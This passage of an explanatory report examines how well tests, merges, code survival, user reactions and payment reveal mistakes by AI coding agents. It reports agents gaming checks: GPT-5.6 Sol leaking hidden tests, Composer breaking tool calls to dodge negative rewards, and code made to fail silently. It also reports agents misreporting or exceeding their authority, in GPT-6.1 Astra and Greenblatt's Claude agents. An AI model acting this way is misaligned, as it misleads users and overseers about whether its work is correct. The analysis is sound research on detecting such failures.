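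Agents often change code that no test runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents. About half of those that changed a program's code did not change its tests. In the projects that the researchers could build, existing tests executed 61.5% of the agents' new lines in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 65% of the Python pull requests, the tests executed none of the new lines, so they could all pass even if the new code was wrong.

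The agents' own tests closed only part of this gap. In Python pull requests that came with tests, those tests raised the share of new lines executed from 24.8% to 34.5%, and fewer than a quarter of the pull requests saw any increase. The worst-tested code was error handling, which runs only when something goes wrong, such as a missing file. Tests missed as much as 86% of it in Java and 81% in Python. Users rarely trigger this code either, so they are likely to overlook the same mistakes.

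### Changes that passed the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects, and automated tests decide whether an agent has solved each one. In March 2026, METR reported a study in which it asked four people who actively maintain three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review agents' solutions. They accepted each change or requested improvements, as they would in their ordinary work, without knowing whether a human or an AI had written it. They reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

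Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

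In the invented 50-step task earlier, 18% of the runs that looked clean contained a hidden error. METR's result is a measured counterpart, but it counts a wider range of faults. Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for turning down a change that had passed:

- The code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.
- The change broke other code.
- The change didn't solve the problem, or had bugs.

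The program does the wrong thing only in the last two, though poor code can cause errors later. The mix of problems differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its passing changes didn't do what they were supposed to. Claude Sonnet 4.5's gains over Claude Opus 4 were mostly in code quality.

The tests were much more reliable when they failed a change. METR had maintainers review the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of those problems. This sample is small, but it suggests that a failed test is much stronger evidence of wrong work than a passed test is of right work.

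METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise after feedback. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. Other conditions favoured the agents, since METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing tests. The tasks were small, with human solutions averaging about 17 changed lines, and larger changes may leave more room for faults that tests miss.

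### When an agent games the check

A test result is also useful only if the agent didn't cheat to get it. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

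The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

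METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Even so, the table shows how far a check can mislead someone who sees only its result. METR separated the cheating from the honest solutions by looking at how the model had reached its results. A user who saw only that the checks had passed couldn't make that distinction, which is the situation in the bottom row.

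Agents in ordinary projects may not need an exploit, because they can often read and edit the tests. If a maker also uses test results as a reward signal, it will reward every trick it fails to detect. Researchers call such tricks reward hacking, meaning that the agent scores well on the signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

### Why maintainers reject agents' work

Merging brings in human judgment, which can catch faults that tests miss. METR's maintainers were paid to review every change, but maintainers of ordinary projects may not review changes at all. Much of the 2026 research on merging uses AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub up to August 2025, so its figures describe agents that are now more than a year old.

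Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, found that maintainers of popular projects merged 71% of 33,596 pull requests by AI coding agents. The researchers then sampled 600 rejected ones and looked for the main reason each was rejected. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, did the same for 306 rejected bug fixes, excluding those by OpenAI's Codex.

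| Main reason for rejection | Ehsani and colleagues, all kinds of change | Abujadallah and colleagues, bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody engaged with it, or it closed after inactivity | 38% | 17% |
| Other work duplicated or replaced it | 23% | 6% |
| It failed automated checks | 17% | 7% |
| The code was incorrect or incomplete | 6% | 6% |
| No clear reason | Not a category | 49% |

In both samples, reviewers explicitly called the code incorrect or incomplete in only about 6% of rejections. Failed checks add more cases of faulty work, and some abandoned changes were surely wrong too, but nobody said so. If an agent's maker counted every rejection as an error, it would penalise the agent for duplicating a colleague's work or submitting a change when the maintainer was busy.

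In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) tested whether merge and rejection labels reflect an agent's ability. They inspected 717 human-reviewed pull requests by hand. Of the 353 rejections, 35.7% were clear failures by the agent, 31.2% were related to the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. The share of rejections caused by agent failures is therefore between 36% and 69%, depending on how many of the unexplained ones were also agent failures. They conclude that the labels alone are unreliable indicators of performance.

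### What a merge leaves unclear

In the same study, maintainers merged 79.1% of the accepted changes with no visible round of feedback and no commits by a reviewer. The agent may have got the work right the first time, or nobody may have looked closely. In another 15.4%, a reviewer asked for revisions or changed the code, so part of the credit belongs to a human.

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) also found human contributions when they audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, a human had made some in 22%, and a human had made all in 6%.

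Merge rates also depend on when a human checks the work. Maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of those by GitHub's Copilot. Rahman and colleagues explain that a developer using Codex typically reviews the work before opening the pull request, so many bad results are never counted. *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that half of the closed Codex pull requests without tests had closed within about two minutes. Copilot's workflow puts more of its unfinished work in public, where it can be rejected.

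Acceptance rates also depend on which projects are sampled. The early study *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests, compared with 91.0% of those the same developers wrote without it. In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, Claude Code's rate was 59%. The samples differ in their projects and dates, and the lower figure includes pull requests that were still open.

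Merge rates also vary widely by kind of task. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. An agent trained on merges without an adjustment for this could raise its score by writing more documentation.

*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that merging was most strongly associated with whether anyone had reviewed the change. Large changes were merged less often, as were changes whose branch history was rewritten during review. Adding tests made no significant difference after the researchers accounted for the other factors. Haque and colleagues also found similar merge rates with and without tests for four of the five agents, but Devin's pull requests were merged less often when they included tests. Tests tend to come with larger changes, which may explain these results. Even so, an agent gains few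 extra merges by giving reviewers a better way to check its work.

### How closely reviewers read

Agents produce code faster than people can read it, so what a merge means may change as their use grows. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this at a software company with several hundred engineers in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, developers were opening about twice as many pull requests each as in early 2025, and AI had written roughly 90% of them.

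| Measure | Start of the study | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment in the review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The merge rate fell only slightly, but by the end only about one pull request in five had a written comment from a human reviewer. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. He and colleagues point out that the merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review becomes lenient or automated, because pull requests no longer have to pass the same check.

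The researchers also looked for problems after merging. Reverts, in which someone undoes an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, a revert depends on someone noticing the fault and tracing it to the right change, and people who read less code may notice fewer faults. The researchers add that these measures miss defects, outages and code that has become harder to maintain. The company was also not typical, because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools.

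*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review in public projects fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human work. In projects that merged work without review, maintainers did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. An unreviewed test may later be the only evidence that other code is right, though skipping review seems sensible for any single test change because a bad test breaks nothing immediately.

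A recorded review doesn't guarantee that a human read the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues in which automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in the repositories of 224 organisations with AI projects, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about eight points lower. By June 2026, human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted work and to 46% for the rest.

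When reviewers do read agents' code, they may not look for its typical faults. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents wrote significantly more redundant code than humans, repeating logic that the project already had, yet reviewers' comments on it were more neutral or positive. The researchers suggest that reviewers are less wary of code that works and looks tidy. However, tone doesn't always show what a reviewer thinks of the code. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) notes that negative comments often concern presentation, and that maintainers merged some changes they had criticised. It also found that reviewers responded faster to pull requests with better-structured descriptions. Agents often write these descriptions, so a persuasive one may speed up a merge whether or not the code is right.

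Not all the evidence points to careless reviewing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that humans went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-written code than human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable human ones.

### What happens to merged code

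Faults that tests and reviewers missed can show up later. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and colleagues followed nearly 649,000 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects for at least five months. They counted a line as modified when a later commit changed or deleted it. With every pull request weighted equally, developers had modified 35% of the human lines, 24% of the lines from agents that work under a developer's supervision (mainly Copilot and Codex), and 38% of the lines from Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous engineer. Overall, agents' code wasn't modified sooner than human code.

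The result depends on how researchers count. A single pull request contributed 42% of Devin's lines, so weighting every line equally largely measures how long that one change lasted. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed much the same code in 88 ways. In almost all the estimates for supervised agents, their code lasted longer than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 analyses found that its code changed sooner than human code when they treated every line as independent, but only three did after accounting for commits that often change many lines in the same project.

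It is also unsettled whether agents' code needs more repairs than human code. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller in which agents' code lasted about as long as human code but received about 1.5 times as many bug-fixing changes. When Rahman's team repeated that design on their own data, the finding depended on how they classified the reason for each change. Simple keyword rules often didn't match human judgments. In the team's earlier work, a search for "auth" had also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that credits a contributor, which created a false difference.

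Code survival would be weak evidence of correctness even if it were measured perfectly. In *Will It Survive?*, only 36% of the changes to agents' code were bug fixes, about the same as for human code (33%). Developers made the rest for other reasons, most often to improve or extend the program. Faulty code can also survive for years if nobody uses it.

### Ranking the signals

| Signal | When it arrives | Does a bad result mean wrong work? | What a good result leaves open |
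|---|---|---|---|
| The program runs | Seconds | Usually, unless the computer's set-up is at fault | Any error that doesn't stop the program |
| It passes tests | Minutes | Usually; tests rejected a valid solution on 1 of 27 problems in METR's check | Untested cases, cheating, poor code |
| Maintainers merge it | From minutes to days; the median was 13 hours for Copilot | Often not; 36% of rejections were clear agent failures | Whether anyone read it |
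| It is still unchanged months later | Lines that changed did so after a median of 40 days | Often not; 36% of changes were bug fixes | Whether anyone uses it |

The early signals are better at identifying wrong work. Later signals can in principle reveal more kinds of fault, but they also reflect many things besides correctness and may arrive after the maker has released a new model.

The best feedback on correctness for an agent maker probably comes from tests that the agent neither wrote nor could tamper with, because they are fast and their failures are hard to dismiss. A merge comes second if a human has reviewed the change in detail, since METR's maintainers caught many faults that tests had missed. Without such a review, a merge adds little. Whether the program runs comes third, because it exposes only gross failures. Whether the code survives comes last for judging a single change,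 although it can help a maker compare thousands of changes.

Many people who use coding agents have only the third of these. The owner of the small firm has no maintainers to review the invoice program, and the agent probably wrote any tests the program has.

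## Do companies that learn from agent users end up fixing the right mistakes?

Many people who use agents give the company neither reliable tests nor code reviews. They keep the agent's work, change it, complain or stop using the agent. Some companies train on these reactions directly, and others use complaints to find faults in their products. Published accounts suggest that both methods work for mistakes that users notice soon. Companies seem to find other mistakes mostly through their own tests, if at all.

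### A new version every five hours

One of the most detailed accounts comes from the company that makes Cursor. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how it trains Composer, its own coding model, on what customers do. RL stands for reinforcement learning, which means training with reward signals. Companies usually train coding models in simulated projects, but Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. They therefore use real sessions, in a repeating cycle:

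1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and turns them into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and updates them.
4. It runs the new version through its own tests, including one called CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
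5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to customers who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. This speed keeps the training data fresh, which matters because users' reactions to an old version are a poorer guide to what the current one should change. The signal is still noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

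Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test and published three results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the project | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These changes are encouraging, but they don't show that Composer made fewer mistakes. Suppose 20% of its edits are wrong, and users complain about 40% of the wrong edits and 5% of the right ones. The complaint rate is then 12%, and a relative fall of 3.13% would bring it to about 11.6%. That could happen if the share of wrong edits fell from 20% to 18.9%, or if Composer made just as many mistakes but users complained about only 38.1% of them.

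The figure for edits that users keep is similarly ambiguous, because in the sessions Baumann and colleagues studied, developers kept more of the agent's code where a scan found the most security warnings. Shorter waits may also have improved users' mood. Both measures are probably close to what Cursor trained the model to improve, so neither is an independent check on the training.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

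Jackson and colleagues report two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, such as a garbled request to read a file. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it didn't receive the negative reward.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a run discarded because of a broken call counts as 0. If Composer completes a task 30% of the time, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so breaking the call scores better. The same is true of any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, an honest attempt always does at least as well.

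The other trick involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and Composer learned that it got no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Asking is often right, since the owner of the firm would rather answer a question about payment terms than get a guess. But a quirk in the reward function meant that asking never became the worse option, and the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward.

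### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's reaction and the reward is a possible weak point. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation scores higher, while real users want their work done and will object, so their complaints about each attempted hack act as bug reports.

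Cursor's examples only partly support this. Both tricks left the user without a finished edit, which is easy to notice. But Cursor caught the excess questions by monitoring the editing rate, and it doesn't say that a user complaint exposed either trick. Both tricks worked because users' disappointment never affected the reward signal.

The claim is even weaker for tricks that users like. If Composer learned to write more reassuring reports, users might complain less and keep more edits, and both published measures would improve without anyone filing a bug report. Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which users preferred in an A/B test. Jackson and colleagues say that a higher score means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". It is unclear whether the reward does, because users can want a correct program and still reward a faulty one.

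Companies can also catch more problems in simulated training than Cursor suggests. They can inspect simulated runs for cheating, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Cursor, which sells the model it describes, could test its claim by having engineers review a random sample of the edits that users kept, but its post includes no such check.

### Will longer tasks bring "crisper" feedback?

Most Composer interactions are short, and Cursor gets a reaction within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work more in the background and return to the user only every few hours. They predict that feedback will become rarer but "crisper", because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of one edit. This is Cursor's own forecast, made while it was still adapting its training to these longer tasks.

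The prediction agrees with one result of the invented 50-step task, where the correctness gap rose from 0.80 to 0.87. But that improvement may not make up for the lost feedback. The random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of reactions, so if developers react a tenth as often, the average becomes about three times as noisy. The gap would then have to be about three times as large for the maker to learn as much, rising from 0.2 to roughly 0.63, for example.

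A single judgment of an afternoon's work also gives little indication of which step went wrong. Cursor can see the log, but Wang and colleagues found that it can be unclear where a failure began even with a complete log.

Some results of an agent's work also appear only after the user first reacts. If an agent's change sends out payment reminders on the wrong day, the owner may not find out for three weeks. By then, Cursor could have produced more than 100 new versions of its model. Cursor could wait three weeks before rewarding a run, but it would then be training on reactions to an old model, which it wants to avoid. A company that updates its model this often will therefore learn mostly from mistakes that users notice quickly.

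### Learning from the user's next message

Academic researchers have also tested whether a model can improve from ordinary conversations, without ratings. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained four small open models on about 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI chat models. For each reply, their method takes the user's next message and shows it to the model together with the original request. It then recalculates how likely the model would have been to write each word of the reply:

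score of a word = log [ P(word | request and next message) / P(word | request) ]

Training makes words with a positive score more likely and words with a negative score less likely. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, the model adds a sentence, and the user objects. If the probability of an added word falls from 0.40 to 0.10 once the model has seen the objection, the word's score is log(0.10/0.40), or about −1.4. This method can locate the part of the reply that caused the complaint, whereas a thumbs-down would count against the whole reply. Messages unrelated to the reply, such as a request for a sum after help with an email, have little effect.

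The gains were modest. Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, improved on all five tests, for example from 83.9 to 85.0 on following instructions and from 14.0 to 15.5 on a set of maths and coding prompts. A smaller model in the same family gained eight points on a test of general answer quality but dropped from 9.0 to 7.8 on the maths and coding prompts. These results used conversations selected for signs of feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B's score on the maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Follow-up messages therefore seem to be a more reliable guide to what users want than to whether the work is correct, though the differences are small.

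Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method's training maximises the reward of the user writing the messages. If that user mistakenly objects to a correct answer, the model may learn to give a wrong one. In a separate test with a simulated user who had fixed style preferences, the model beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed another simulated user's preferences, the model soon followed. The researchers warn that follow-ups could reward evasive or misleading answers.

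The method also couldn't use conversations in which the user never replied, which were around 6,000 of the 20,000 selected. Someone who gets a wrong answer and leaves therefore has no effect on the model. The study didn't involve agents. A developer's next message to an agent might well be better evidence, since it can contain the error that appeared when the code ran.

### Code that doesn't crash

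Jamie Twiss argued in IEEE Spectrum in 2026 that learning from users has already made coding assistants worse in one way. Users reject code that crashes but accept code that skips a safety check or makes up plausible data, because it runs, so a model trained on acceptance would learn to write code that fails silently. Twiss gave models a program that failed because its data had no column called "index_value" and asked for a fix without commentary. No change to the code could really solve the problem, because the data was missing. GPT-5 removed the error by using each row's position in the table instead, so the program ran but produced meaningless numbers.

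Any reward like Cursor's that lacks an independent check would create the incentive Twiss describes. His evidence that it caused the behaviour is weak, because he could see what the models wrote but not how OpenAI had trained them. A model trained only to pass automated tests might learn the same habit, since hiding an error can be enough to pass. In a forum discussion of the article, TheFogan considered the test small and narrow but useful as an anecdote. Another commenter objected that asking for a fix and no explanation invites a bad solution, but agreed that the output was getting worse.

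Other evidence fits Twiss's account but doesn't confirm it. METR's maintainers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more changes that passed the tests without doing their job than its predecessor did. Faulty code makes up a shrinking share of developers' complaints, which could mean that its faults have become harder to notice, or simply that the code has improved. Settling the question would require training two copies of a coding model, one on acceptance alone and one on acceptance plus a check of the results, and counting each copy's silent errors. The closest study is Liang and colleagues' comparison of two shopping chatbots, in which the one trained on immediate judgments gave much worse advice.

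### When users said that Claude had got worse

Users can also report problems in words that a company's staff read. Anthropic has twice published accounts of periods when people complained about Claude's quality and turned out to be right. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run the models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in spring 2026 to the software around the models.

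| Fault | What users could notice | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers, often for the rest of the conversation | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| A faulty setting corrupted some output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| A bug sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | Erratic quality | 25 August 2025 | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 10 and 18 |
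| Claude Code thought less by default | It seemed less intelligent | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction told Claude Code to write less | Poorer code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

In both periods, the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. The server bug, for example, initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and 16% in its worst hour. Suppose users complain about 12% of ordinary answers and 50% of damaged ones. The bug would at first have raised the complaint rate from 12% to 12.3%, which nobody would notice, and at its peak to 18%. Negative reports did jump on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to a routine change it made that day in how it spread requests across its servers.

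InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users described the problem very differently depending on when they used the product and which parts they used. The three changes had affected different groups of users at different times.

Anthropic's internal checks missed all of these problems at first. In 2025 its tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. In 2026 human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning. The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and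 confirm the cause once it was looking.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default thinking level after users complained that the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. The company's tests had suggested that less thinking would save a lot of time and make the answers only slightly worse. Users then complained about quality. As with ChatGPT's router, they had noticed the delay before they noticed that it improved the answers. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it alone, and after a month the company restored the old default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

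The instruction telling Claude Code to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of Claude Code's instructions at a time, and one test linked this instruction to a 3% drop. Users alone probably could not have traced a decline of that size to a single instruction, but their complaints prompted the investigation.

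The programmer Willison (2026) concluded that the high volume of complaints had been "grounded in real problems", although the models weren't to blame. These users could compare the product with how it had worked a few weeks before, which most people judging an agent can't do. The participants in Anthropic's market experiment had no such comparison and barely noticed when a weaker model represented them. Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal that a product has become worse than that it has always made a certain mistake. Anthropic gave most of the credit to people who had sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples its engineers could reproduce.

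### A model that customers never used

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex in October, because its own tests had found faults. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarises the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety tests.

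OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the earlier model, gives an idea of what such tests cover. It has sections on deception in coding, obeying restrictions, and the model's behavior when its search tool is broken. It also reports how often the model makes things up in cases that users had flagged, so complaints are one source of test material.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Users can easily see that a task is unfinished, but they can tell that a report is inaccurate only when something contradicts it. Even so, inaccurate reports make up a growing share of developers' complaints. The model thus improved on a fault that users readily notice while getting worse on one that they often can't. This may be a coincidence, or a side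 effect of training the model to push through obstacles. Jain said it was difficult to let an agent do this while keeping it within its permissions. OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that each model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to customers. Some of the reporting problem remained. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary of its tests, in which the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Internal tests can find a fault that customers would miss, but the company still has to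 decide how much of it to accept.

### Agents that learn to look successful

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in April 2026 that companies would fix the noticeable faults first. His essay, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, starts from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks whose results were hard to check, the agents often skipped parts, claimed to have finished and played down problems. For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several jobs at once. The agent wrote the new functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and the agent described the omission in its summary as a way to preserve compatibility.

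Greenblatt attributes this mainly to training. Companies have to reward agents for work that is hard to grade, and an agent that quietly skips the difficult part can score better than one that tries it and visibly fails. Training then reinforces whatever looks like success, a tendency he calls "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects the agents have learned a set of habits and do something like motivated reasoning, and he doesn't think they are plotting. His impression is that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work.

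Customers dislike being misled, and AI companies need reliable agents for their own research, so there is a commercial reason to fix this. In an appendix, Greenblatt considers how they might do it:

- They could collect better data and labels for work that is fairly easy to verify. Agents would improve on that work and perhaps not on anything else.
- They could concentrate on goals that are easy to measure, and get enough value from those to leave the rest alone.
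- They could develop better ways to supervise tasks on which human experts mostly agree. This would help with some of the harder work.
- They could find general methods that carry good behaviour over from easy tasks to hard ones. This might mostly solve the problem, unless the AI was deliberately scheming against its makers.

He concludes that commercial incentives "might help a bunch" but won't solve the problem, because they only weakly encourage good work on confusing questions whose answers no one can check. He also thinks companies may neglect the problem even where fixing it would make them money. He worries most about AI safety research, which is hard to judge and which he expects companies to hand over to AI systems.

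Greenblatt expects companies to train on real use, as Cursor does, partly to remove these faults, but he sees a danger in it. An agent rewarded for real-world outcomes may learn to care whether anyone discovers its tricks, or even try to tamper with the process that computes its reward. Composer did something related but harmless when it made broken tool calls, which exploited how Cursor collected its data.

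His forecast is more optimistic than the essay's title. He gives about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the agents, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually eliminated. Both figures are for tasks like those he was then giving agents, scaled up as the agents improve. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with this, since it got better at finishing tasks and worse at reporting on them, although OpenAI chose not to sell it. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

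### How typical is Greenblatt's experience?

Greenblatt stresses that his use of agents is unusual, because he gives them very difficult tasks, often outside ordinary software engineering, and lets groups of them run for a long time without supervision. He expects people who work closely with an agent on typical programming tasks to see much less of this behaviour. Transluce's figures are consistent with that, since severe overselling was rare in both sets of sessions it examined. Greenblatt also relies largely on his own impressions, mostly of models from one company.

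Greenblatt gives reasons for caution about treating developers' tests as evidence that current models are well aligned. He found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much worse in use than Anthropic's favourable descriptions had led him to expect. Anthropic has since described Claude Mythos Preview as "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Greenblatt guesses that it is somewhat better behaved than its predecessors, and he accepts that Anthropic may have been improving steadily from a low starting point. But he adds that a fixed set of tests becomes easier as models improve, while misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview impossible tasks and clearly told it not to cheat, it still cheated about 20% of the time.

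Another reply is that many of these failures are ordinary incompetence. An agent that wrongly reports success may have misunderstood the task or believed another agent's misleading summary. Greenblatt concedes that he often can't tell whether a failure was an honest mistake. The user gets an incorrect report either way. The distinction matters a great deal to the agent's maker, though, because a more capable model would make fewer honest mistakes but might be better at hiding deliberate deception.

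When Greenblatt asked an agent directly whether it had completed all of its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. Having a separate AI review the work also gave mostly accurate results. With checks tailored to his own tasks, he estimates that he resolved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. A company that makes agents could build such questions into its product, giving users a more truthful report to react to. But Greenblatt cautions that any particular check becomes less reliable once a company optimises against it. If Cursor or Anthropic began to reward agents for their answers to that question, the answers would come under the same pressure as the reports they were meant to correct.

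## Does paying only for outcomes reward correct work?

Training an agent on users' reactions rewards the model for work that users seem to like, while outcome-based pricing rewards the company, because the customer pays only when the agent delivers a defined result. A company that earns nothing from failed work has a strong reason to find out why it failed, so payment could be very useful feedback. Whether payment tracks correctness depends on how the contract defines the result and who decides whether the agent has delivered it.

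The best-documented contracts are for customer service, where a seller supplies the agent, a business pays for it and puts it on its website, and the end customer asks the question. The customer is often the only one who finds out whether the answer solved the problem, but the business is the one that can stop paying. A developer using a coding agent can usually do both.

Suppose the owner of the small firm uses such an agent to answer questions about invoices. A customer asks when his invoice is due, and the agent tells him he has 30 days. His contract gives him 60, but he believes the agent, replies "OK, thanks" and leaves. The owner would spot the mistake immediately if she read the conversation, but she bought the agent so that she wouldn't have to. Because the customer seems satisfied, the seller bills the owner.

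### What counts as a resolution

Fin, a customer-service agent launched by the software company Intercom in 2023, charges $0.99 for each problem it resolves. Sher describes two kinds of resolution in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. In a confirmed resolution, the customer says something like "That helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. When Fin runs inside another company's helpdesk software, it counts 24 hours of silence after its last answer as an assumed resolution.

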